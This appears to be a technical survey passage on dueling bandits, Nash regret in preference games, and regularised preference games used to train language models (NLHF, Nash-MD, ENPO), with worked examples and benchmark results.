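An opponent in rock-paper-scissors can raise the learner's external regret while losing heavily. In the construction by Maiti and colleagues, the opponent plays rock about a third of the time, paper about two-thirds and scissors never, so paper and scissors each beat it by 1/3 on average. Shifting its probabilities by 1/(16√T), where T is the number of rounds, makes one of the two slightly better, but the learner can't tell which. For at least one direction of the shift, the learner's external regret is at least √T/128, which is about 8 over a million rounds. Over the same rounds, a learner whose external regret is below T/10 wins at least 233,000 more duels than it loses. Maiti and colleagues add that the value of the game is a fixed standard even when the opponent adapts, unlike the best move in hindsight.

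The same idea explains why external regret cannot be a power of log T, even for a learner that knows the matrix exactly. In the example with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1), suppose the opponent plays column 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε in every round or 1/2 − ε in every round. Row 1 is better by 1.5ε in the first case, and row 2 is better by 1.5ε in the second. A learner that plays row 1 with probability x falls short of the better row by 1.5ε(1 − x) and 1.5εx respectively, and one of these is at least 0.75ε. If ε is of order 1/√T, the learner can't reliably distinguish the cases, so its external regret is of order √T in at least one of them. A learner that always plays row 1 with probability 2/3 earns exactly 1/2 per round in both cases and has zero Nash regret.

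A learner still needs low external regret to exploit weak opponents. Maiti and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can achieve both external regret of order √T and Nash regret that grows only as a power of log T.

### How the opponent's deviations pay for the learner's errors

The opponent can exploit an error in the learner's strategy only by favouring particular columns, and the learner can see this. The algorithm of Maiti and colleagues first plays the estimated equilibrium until it has identified the support, then keeps adjusting its strategy in response to the opponent's moves.

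In a simplified version for the example matrix, suppose that after 10,000 rounds the learner's estimate of the right probability for row 1 is 0.005 too low. Against column 1, row 1's payoff is 0.75 higher than row 2's, so an opponent who always plays column 1 gains 0.75 × 0.005 = 0.00375 per round. If the learner doesn't react, it loses 37.5 over the next 10,000 rounds.

Suppose the learner now adjusts after each round, changing the probability of row 1 by 0.0001 times row 1's advantage in the column the opponent just played. This advantage is 0.75 in column 1 and −0.75 in column 2. The probability may move at most 0.01 from the original estimate. If the opponent keeps playing column 1, the error disappears after 67 rounds, by which time the learner has lost about 0.13 in total. The probability then keeps rising until it is 0.005 too high, after which the opponent loses 0.00375 per round.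 After 10,000 rounds, the learner is about 37 ahead.

The opponent could also alternate between the columns, but against equal play of both columns every strategy pays 1/2, so it would gain almost nothing. A short calculation covers all other sequences. Let dₜ be the learner's probability for row 1 minus the right one, gₜ the advantage of row 1 in the column played, and η the step size. The loss in round t is −dₜgₜ, and the adjustment gives

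dₜ₊₁² ≤ (dₜ + ηgₜ)² = dₜ² + 2ηdₜgₜ + η²gₜ².

The limit on how far the probability may move can only reduce the distance, as long as the right probability lies within that limit. Rearranging and adding up over the rounds gives

total loss ≤ d₁²/(2η) + (η/2) Σₜ gₜ².

In the example this is 0.125 + 0.28, or about 0.4, whatever the opponent plays. Errors in the estimated advantages add only a constant, because they are of order 1/√t after t rounds of data and the formula multiplies them by a distance that is also of that order.

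The formula also shows why Hedge moves too fast. A learner that knows nothing about the right strategy has to allow for a distance d₁ of about 1, and then even the best step size gives a bound of order √T. Here the estimated matrix has already reduced the distance to about 1/√T, so steps of order 1/T keep both terms bounded. Hedge moves by about 1/√T per round. UCB moves too slowly, by about T^(−3/2) per round according to Maiti and colleagues.

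The full algorithm restarts the adjustment from a better estimate each time the number of rounds doubles, so there are about log T periods. The learner must allow for larger errors to be confident that the right strategy is within range, so its loss in each period is of order log T. The total Nash regret is therefore of order log² T, with a constant that depends on the matrix.

Maiti and colleagues prove this for every finite game if the learner sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix after each round. In tests against an opponent that played best replies, with up to 100 moves per player and ten million rounds, the regret of Hedge and of the estimated equilibrium grew roughly as √T in the long run, while the new algorithm's regret grew more and more slowly. If the learner sees only the payoff of the pair of moves played, their proof covers only games with two moves per player, which excludes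 preference cycles because those need at least three options.

### Competing with the best single option

In *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the weaker benchmark mentioned earlier, the best worst-case payoff of any single option. They call the learner's shortfall from this benchmark pure-strategy maximin regret. If there is a Condorcet winner, the benchmark is zero and this regret equals Nash regret.

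For that case, Ito and colleagues prove that Tsallis-INF has Nash regret of order

(1/δ) Σᵢ log T / P(c,i),

where δ is the smallest margin by which c beats another option. The learner doesn't have to see what the opponent plays. In self-play, the bound has no factor of 1/δ.

The proof again weighs the opponent's deviations against the learner's errors. If the opponent always plays c, the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem. Each time the opponent plays something else, the learner's records become less reliable, but the opponent gives up at least δ compared with playing c. Let S be the sum in the formula above and C the number of times the opponent deviates from c. Ignoring constants, the regret is at most S + √(CS) − δC. This bound is largest when C is about S/δ², which gives a regret of at most about S/δ.

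A learner that can't see the opponent's options can't avoid the extra factor in general. Ito and colleagues prove this with a game that has two moves per player, and their idea also works for duels. Suppose c beats i and j by δ each, and i always beats j. The opponent mostly plays c, but plays j in slightly less than a fraction δ of the rounds. The average results of c and i then differ only by order δ². The learner needs about 1/δ⁴ rounds to tell them apart and loses about δ² in each, so its total loss is of order 1/δ².

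If the learner does see the opponent's options, it can use Maximin-UCB. Maximin-UCB computes optimistic estimates much as matrix-game UCB does, but plays the single option with the best worst-case estimate instead of a mixed strategy. With a Condorcet winner, its regret is of order log T times the sum of 1/|P(a,b)| over all pairs of options that do not tie. For the six retrieval functions, this sum is about 206, while the factor in front of log T for Tsallis-INF is about 520. Almost half of the 206 comes from two close contests, 3 against 5 and 5 against 6, each with a margin of 0.02. If weak options are even closer to one another, Tsallis-INF has the better bound.

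### Optimistic Payoff Balancing

Zhang extended the log² T bound to every finite game in which the learner sees the opponent's move and a noisy payoff for the pair that came up. The main difficulty is that the opponent decides which columns the learner gets to know. Some estimates may be accurate and others poor, and with more than two moves per player several adjustments affect one another. The algorithm, Optimistic Payoff Balancing, works as follows:

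1. It builds a matrix from the average payoffs, but gives every pair that has come up fewer than h times the highest possible payoff, 1. The threshold h grows as the square of the logarithm of the planned length of the run.
2. It computes a nearly optimal reference strategy for this matrix. Among all such strategies, it picks one that keeps the probabilities of the learner's moves, and its advantage over each opposing move, as far from zero as possible. This is important when there are several equilibria, because another choice might leave out a move that the learner needs.
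3. It identifies the opposing moves that only tie with the optimal strategy. In a preference game with a unique winner, these are the options in the winner's support. The optimal strategy earns the same payoff against all of them, so each difference between two such payoffs should be zero. The algorithm selects independent differences, starting with the most accurately estimated ones.
4. After each round, it adjusts the strategy according to the opponent's move, as in the example with two rows. There is one adjustable number for each selected difference. A more uncertain difference gets a wider range, and the algorithm shrinks the estimated effects towards zero so that noise alone does not cause a change.
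5. It rebuilds the matrix and the reference strategy whenever the count of some pair reaches h, 2h, 4h and so on.

The algorithm doesn't need to know T. It restarts after runs of 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 rounds and so on, with the length of each run the square of the one before. For every payoff matrix A there is a constant C(A) such that the Nash regret is at most C(A) log²(eT) for every T. The bound holds against every adaptive opponent, even if the game has several equilibria.

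Two inequalities carry the proof. Consider the rounds between two rebuilds, and let ℓ be proportional to the logarithm of the run's planned length. Let U measure how one-sided the opponent's play has been and V the accumulated cost of estimation errors. For long enough runs,

regret ≤ bℓ + bV − U and V ≤ aℓ + aεU,

where a and b depend on the matrix and ε = 1/√ℓ. According to the first inequality, the learner earns U from one-sided play. The second limits how large V can be without such play. If the opponent's moves are balanced, the learner soon has enough new observations for a rebuild, which ends the period before the errors add up. Together they give

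regret ≤ b(1 + a)ℓ − (1 − abε)U.

As the runs get longer, ε shrinks, and eventually the factor in front of U is no longer negative. The gain from the opponent's one-sidedness then offsets the loss from all the errors it makes possible, leaving only a term of order log T. There are about log T rebuilds, so the total is of order log² T.

At least one of the two logarithms is unavoidable. If the opponent always plays the Condorcet winner, the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem, in which regret has to grow as log T.

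### When the opponent's option is hidden

Sometimes the learner sees only whether it won. Maiti and colleagues mention ride-sharing firms, which may see the effects of a competitor's decisions without knowing how the competitor matched riders with drivers. Ito and colleagues use a matrix of three zeros and a −1 to prove that, with such limited feedback, regret of order √T is unavoidable in some fixed games.

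Their example can be restated as duels. Suppose that options a, b and j all tie with one another, except that j always beats b. The opponent plays a in most rounds and j in one round out of every √T. Over a million rounds, j appears about 1,000 times. A learner that plays b a third of the time meets j with it about 333 times and loses each of those duels. These losses pull its average score with b only 0.001 below zero, while the standard error after 333,000 duels is 0.0017, so the learner can't tell that anything is wrong with b.

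The problem is easy if the learner can see which options the opponent plays. If option b loses all ten duels against option j, the two are very unlikely to be evenly matched, and the learner can stop playing b.

For preference games, the best growth rates in T from these results are as follows, leaving out constants that depend on the matrix:

| The learner sees | Preference matrix | Nash regret | Method |
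|---|---|---|---|
| Only results | Any | √(KT) | Tsallis-INF |
| Only results | Condorcet winner | log T | Tsallis-INF, by Ito and colleagues |
| Only the opponent's options | Any | K√T | Copycat, by Feldman |
| Both | An option beats or ties every other | log T | Maximin-UCB, by Ito and colleagues |
| Both | Any | log² T | Optimistic Payoff Balancing, by Zhang |

### How large the constants are

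Zhang proves that C(A) is finite but does not estimate its size, and reports no experiments. The published settings suggest that the advantage over √T appears only in extremely long runs. With three options, a learner that has played a million rounds is in a run with a planned length of 4.3 billion. In that run h is about 18,000, so the algorithm needs at least 163,000 observations across the nine ordered pairs before it uses their averages. With 100 options, it needs more than 200 million in total.

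The adjustments in step 4 can start even later. Suppose three options form a cycle with equal margins, and the learner has estimated those margins accurately. With the published thresholds, no opposing option passes the test for a tie until the run that begins after about 4.3 billion rounds. Until then, the algorithm makes no adjustments and plays a fixed estimate of the winner between rebuilds, much like the method for which Maiti and colleagues proved a √T lower bound. Different thresholds might work much better in practice, but the proof uses the published ones.

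The constants in the other bounds are also large. The constant in the bound for Maiti and colleagues' general algorithm can grow exponentially with the size of the support, because the algorithm has to estimate determinants. Their experiments showed no such growth for supports of up to 100 moves. When each player has two moves and payoffs within each row and column differ by at least Δ, their bound is of order log T/Δ³ + log² T/Δ². With Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, this expression is about 33,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

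For the six retrieval functions over a million rounds, the log T bound for Tsallis-INF is about three million, which is more than the number of duels. The ordinary √(KT) bound for the same algorithm is about 19,600, and it stays lower than the log T bound until about 70 billion rounds.

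## Regularised preference games and the training of language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In a dueling bandit's terms, the prompt is a context, the responses are options, and the model is a mixed strategy over them. Developers often improve the model with the same kind of feedback a dueling bandit uses, by having someone pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Since 2023, researchers have used the equilibrium of the game defined by these comparisons as a training target, usually with a penalty that keeps the new model close to an older one. The penalty can reduce the growth of regret from √T to log T, but it also changes the equilibrium.

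### What a reward score leaves out

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers fit a reward model that gives each response a score r, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which response a beats response b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

Scores put all responses in order, so they can't represent a cycle of preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that this holds for any formula that makes the higher-scoring response win. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often each would be preferred. The language model then learns to play the equilibrium of a game in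 which two players each give a response and try to have theirs preferred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this equilibrium is a von Neumann winner.

One of Munos and colleagues' examples, with round numbers, shows how a reward model handles a cycle of preferences. Suppose 30% of people prefer response 2 to response 1, 35% prefer 1 to 3, and 35% prefer 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between all other pairs. Response 1 has the best average result, so it gets the highest score, and a model that maximises the score always gives response 1, even though response 2 beats it in 65% of duels. The von Neumann winner gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, the score-maximising model switches entirely to response 2, while the von Neumann winner only moves to (0.32, 0.32, 0.36). The von Neumann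 winner can also jump in other cases, as Khalaf and colleagues' example shows.

Munos and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the training data, so the Borda winner gets the highest score if all responses appear equally often in the data. The highest-scoring response, like the Borda winner, can change when the collection of responses changes.

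Even when a reward model's scores are exactly right, the language model with the highest average score can lose more than half of its duels against another. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the language model must produce response 1 exactly twice as often as response 2. It gets the highest average score by giving response 1 two-thirds of the time and response 2 one-third of the time. But a model that always gives response 3 beats this mixture in 50.5% of duels, because the chance of winning levels off as the advantage in score grows, while the average score keeps rising.

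### The game with a penalty

Let μ be the reference, usually the language model before training on preferences. Let KL(p‖μ) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/μ(a)) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a strategy p from it. In the regularised game, each player pays β times its own divergence:

J(p,q) = P(p,q) − β KL(p‖μ) + β KL(q‖μ).

The papers below use win probabilities instead of margins, so β here is twice their penalty coefficient. Munos and colleagues include the penalty because the preference model is more reliable on responses like those in its training data, and because developers may want to keep the new model close to one they know to be safe.

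The game is still symmetric, since J(q,p) = −J(p,q), and its value is still zero. But it has only one equilibrium, even if the original game has many. The penalty makes J strictly concave in p, so there is exactly one best reply to each strategy. No strategy scores above zero against an optimal strategy p, and p scores zero against itself, so p is its own best reply. Any other strategy p′ does worse against p, so J(p′,p) < 0. If p′ were also optimal, the same argument would give J(p,p′) < 0. But these two numbers add up to zero, so there can't be two optimal strategies.

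The best reply to q gives option a a probability proportional to μ(a) exp(P(a,q)/β). At the equilibrium the reply is the strategy itself:

p(a) = μ(a) exp(P(a,p)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Economists know this as a quantal response equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes. Players choose better options more often, but not always. If c beats the only other option by 0.2 and β = 0.1, a uniform reference leads to an equilibrium that plays c only 88% of the time.

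For the cycle with margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and a uniform reference, solving the equation numerically gives:

| Penalty β | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Largest margin of defeat | β log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.067 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.263 | 0.514 | 0.222 | 0.036 | 0.110 |
| 0.01 | 0.324 | 0.505 | 0.170 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |

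### How far the penalty moves the target

The last column is an upper limit on the margin of defeat, and it follows from the value of the game. The equilibrium p guarantees J(p,q) ≥ 0 against every q. Rearranging gives

P(q,p) ≤ β [KL(q‖μ) − KL(p‖μ)].

If q always plays option b and the reference is uniform over K options, then KL(q‖μ) = log K. Since KL(p‖μ) is never negative, no option beats p by more than β log K.

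The inequality also shows that a strategy can beat p on average only if it is further from the reference than p is. For any other strategy, the right-hand side is zero or less.

The scale log K is wrong for language models because the reference is far from uniform. A single response b can beat the equilibrium by at most β log(1/μ(b)). If a response has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the reference gives each a probability of one half, then log(1/μ(b)) is about 69. With β = 0.005, that response could beat the equilibrium by as much as 0.35.

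### Computing the equilibrium

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, assumes that the learner already knows the preferences. Each step has two parts:

1. Mix the current strategy with the reference: m(a) is proportional to p(a)^(1−ηβ) μ(a)^(ηβ).
2. Shift probability towards the options that do well against the mixture: the new p(a) is proportional to m(a) exp(ηP(a,m)).

With a step size η that falls over time, the divergence between the equilibrium and the strategy after T steps is at most 32/(β²(T + 1)). For β = 0.1, about 320,000 steps are enough to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01. Unlike in sparring with Exp3, the current strategy itself converges, so training does not require averaging neural networks.

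Munos and colleagues tested a practical version on summarising Reddit posts, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best variant, which used a mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the reference, beat the RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons and also beat each of the other twelve models. Against the RLHF baseline, plain self-play, with no weight on the reference, won 48.9% of comparisons, and a model trained only against the reference won 14.8%.

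The results contain a cycle. RLHF won 51.1% of comparisons against self-play, self-play won 51.2% against a variant that averages its past parameters, and that variant won 51.0% against RLHF. These margins are small enough to be noise. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods thoroughly, and they warn that the comparison with RLHF is not fair because RLHF used a different learned model.

### Why the penalty gives logarithmic regret

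When the learner doesn't know the preferences, its regularised regret is

R_β(T) = Σₜ max_q J(q,pₜ),

where pₜ is its strategy in round t. This is best-response regret with the penalty included. It counts only one side of the duel. The other side can explore at no cost, which suits training, where only the finished model matters.

The definition would not suit a search engine that shows both options to its users. In the example cycle, if one side plays the von Neumann winner and the other plays uniformly at random, ordinary external regret still grows by about 0.033 per round.

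Suppose the learner estimates the preference matrix and plays the equilibrium p of the estimated regularised game. Let ε be the largest error in any option's estimated margin against p. Lee and colleagues developed an argument for a wide class of penalties, and for this one it takes three steps:

1. In the estimated game, p is the best reply to itself. Any other reply q falls short of it by exactly β KL(q‖p).
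2. In the true game, q may do better than estimated. But p ties with itself in both games, so errors matter only where q differs from p. They add at most ε Σₐ |q(a) − p(a)|, which is at most ε√(2 KL(q‖p)).
3. The reply therefore gains at most ε√(2k) − βk, where k = KL(q‖p). The largest value this can take is ε²/(2β).

Without a penalty, an opponent can move all its probability to the option that the learner has underestimated and gain about ε. The penalty discourages such large moves, so the loss is proportional to the square of the error.

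If the error ε after t rounds is about 1/√t, the loss in that round is at most about 1/(2βt), and the sum of these bounds over T rounds grows as (log T)/β. But the loss is also at most ε, which is the smaller bound until about round 1/(4β²), so the regret bound grows as √T until then. This phase lasts about 25 rounds for β = 0.1 and about 10,000 for β = 0.005.

### Getting enough data

This calculation assumes that the learner has enough data on every response that could matter. Three papers deal with this problem in different ways, but all use dueling-bandit feedback and measure regret against the regularised equilibrium.

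Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, assume that the true preferences belong to a known finite class F. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current strategy and one from the reference. It then finds the model in F that fits all results best, and plays that model's regularised equilibrium in the next round. This is "greedy" because the learner uses its estimates as they are, without adding a bonus for uncertain options. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

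e^(2/β) D log(|F|T/δ).

D is the eluder dimension of the class, which measures how often a new duel can still distinguish between models that agree on the earlier duels. For common classes it grows as log T.

The exponential factor arises because the learner explores using the reference. The equilibrium can play a response up to e^(2/β) times as often as the reference does, which is about 485 million times for β = 0.1. An error that is rare among the reference's responses can therefore be common among the learner's. Lee and colleagues give the full factor in this bound as e^(18/β).

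Lee and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by assuming more. They use their bilinear model, with d known features and an unknown matrix Θ. One side plays the estimated equilibrium. The other draws from an exploration strategy, and C again measures how well its responses cover the feature space. The regularised regret is at most of order

min{d⁴ log² T/(βC), d²√(T/C)},

apart from a logarithm in the second term. As β goes to zero, the bound changes smoothly from log² T to √T. Its size is a weakness, though. C is never larger than 1/d, so with ten features, β = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, both terms exceed a million after a million rounds.

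The result also shows that any strongly convex penalty, not only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is enough for logarithmic rates. A penalty is strongly convex if its curvature never falls below a fixed positive amount. Examples are entropy, which rewards spreading probability across options, and Tsallis entropy, which can favour strategies that use few options.

If the number of features is large but Θ has low rank, at most 2r, Lee and colleagues suggest exploring for m rounds and then committing to one strategy. Because the loss depends on the squared error, each later round has a loss of order 1/(βm). The best m is of order √(T/β), and the regret is of order √(rT/β)/C², up to logarithmic factors. This grows more slowly with T than the usual T^(2/3) regret of methods that explore first and then commit.

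*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* starts from INPO, a method that updates the language model directly from comparisons, without a preference model or an equilibrium solver. INPO explores only by sampling from its current strategy. In the worst case, that strategy stays a fixed distance from equilibrium until the number of samples is of order e^(1/(2β)). With β = 0.02, even 900 million samples can leave the strategy that far from equilibrium with 95% probability. This happens because some responses that would reveal the strategy's weakness are so rare that INPO never produces them.

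The paper's alternative, ENPO, adds a term that keeps each new strategy close to the last one, and an explorer that looks for responses on which the data provide the least information. It assumes a finite class of strategies that contains the equilibrium and the method's target updates. The regret bound is of order √T/β², ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the class, and has no exponential factor. However, round t needs on the order of t³ comparisons, so 100 rounds take about 25 million.

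A variant, BENPO, also uses a preference model and an equilibrium solver. Its explorer looks for the most informative response to each prompt. If the true preferences belong to a finite class F, the sum of the regularised duality gaps is at most of order D log(|F|T/δ)/β.

| Method | Exploration on the second side | Main assumption | Growth in T | Dependence on β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling | Reference | Finite class of preferences | log T, times the eluder dimension | At least e^(2/β) |
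| Greedy sampling, bilinear model | Strategy that covers all features | Bilinear preferences | log² T or √T | 1/β or none |
| ENPO | Adversarial explorer | Finite class of strategies | √T | 1/β² |
| BENPO | Most uncertain responses | Finite class of preferences | log T, times the eluder dimension | 1/β |

The ENPO paper lists Lee and colleagues' bound among those with an exponential factor, but the bound in their theorem contains 1/C instead. The two descriptions could still agree in practice, because C may be tiny if the only available exploration strategy is the reference itself.

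### Driving the penalty to zero

Logarithmic regret against the regularised equilibrium doesn't imply logarithmic regret against the von Neumann winner. In the example cycle with β = 0.1, a learner that plays the regularised equilibrium from the start has zero regularised regret. But option 2 beats that strategy by 0.036 in every round, so the learner's ordinary best-response regret is about 36,000 after a million rounds.

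To reduce this loss, the learner can choose a smaller β. With a uniform reference, the earlier limit on the margin of defeat gives

R_br(T) ≤ R_β(T) + βT log K.

Suppose R_β(T) is about log T/β, the best dependence on β in the table for a logarithmic rate. A smaller β increases this term and reduces the second. The two terms are equal at β = √(log T/(T log K)), where their sum is 2√(T log T log K). For three options and a million rounds, β is about 0.0035 and the bound is about 7,800. The bound again grows as √T, with an additional logarithmic factor. The √T lower bound for mixed winners applies to every learner, so a much better rate is impossible.

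This approach fails altogether with an exponential factor. Over a million rounds, e^(2/β) alone exceeds the number of rounds once β is below 0.145, and at that value the penalty can still increase regret by as much as 0.16 per round. Lee and colleagues make the same criticism of greedy sampling, because its bound becomes meaningless as the penalty approaches zero, even though an unregularised learner can achieve √T regret.

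The logarithmic rates are therefore useful if the developer wants the regularised equilibrium. Wanting it is reasonable if the reference contains information that the comparisons don't, for instance about responses on which the preference model is unreliable. If the developer instead wants a strategy that no alternative can beat, the penalty makes the learning problem look easier than it is.

### Experiments

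Wu and colleagues simulated greedy sampling with six options and β = 2. Its regret was slightly higher than that of methods that deliberately explore, and grew at about the same rate. But with such a strong penalty, the equilibrium gives each option between 0.37 and 2.7 times its reference probability. The exponential factor e^(2/β) is also only 2.7, so the simulation can't show whether that factor is real.

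Language-model training uses much weaker penalties. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* tested DENPO, a simplified ENPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β between 0.00125 and 0.005 in the units used here. Even at 0.005, e^(2/β) has 174 digits, so bounds that contain it don't describe what happens in practice.

Each method ran for three iterations, with 20,000 prompts per iteration. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs on two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which both use language models as judges. XPO is a reward-based method.

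| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default settings | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO, weakest penalty and largest steps | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, weakest penalty and largest steps | 47.9% | 55.1% |

DENPO scores 2.1 percentage points higher than INPO with its default settings on AlpacaEval 2, and 4.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. The difference is much larger with the weakest penalty, where the model trained with INPO became worse than the original. This fits the theory that INPO explores too little, but the experiment also increased the step size when it weakened the penalty, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

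The training preferences came from a reward model that gives each response a single score, so they could not be cyclic for any one prompt. The gains must therefore come from the training method, and the experiment doesn't test whether a preference game handles cycles better.

### How often preferences over model outputs are cyclic

Most of the evidence comes from language models acting as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took four groups of three language models and had a judge compare their responses to the same instructions. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions produced inconsistent preferences, and the rate was highest for three models of similar quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%. Deciding each duel by coin toss would make 25% of triples cyclic, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was not much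 more consistent than chance.

Later models are not always more consistent. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The rates depend on the task and on how similar the answers are, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues.

Many of these cycles may be errors of judgment. GPT-4 Turbo's choices depended partly on which response it saw first, and Xu and colleagues found that this bias contributed to the cycles but did not explain all of them. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consistency within one set of comparisons from stability when the comparisons are repeated. A judge could produce the same cycle every time, or a different cycle-free ranking every time. A cycle appears in the preference matrix only if it persists on average. If a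 judge picks either response with equal probability in every comparison, all margins are zero and every strategy is a von Neumann winner.

Some cycles do have a systematic cause. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a language model's choices can form a cycle because the model switches between several internally consistent orderings. The majority preferences of the three users form a cycle in the same way, but here the different orderings are all within a single model.

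Cycles become rare when researchers compare whole models over many prompts. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of 20 models and found no cycles when they showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders, but a few when they used one random order per comparison. Human votes show a similar pattern. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analysed Chatbot Arena data in which GPT-4 beat every other selected model, although the preferences as a whole did not fit a single ordering.

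These averages are of little use for understanding training, because a language model chooses between responses to one prompt at a time. If preferences cycle in one direction on some prompts and in the opposite direction on others, the cycles cancel out in the average. To measure cycles on a single prompt, researchers would need many people to compare the same few responses to it.
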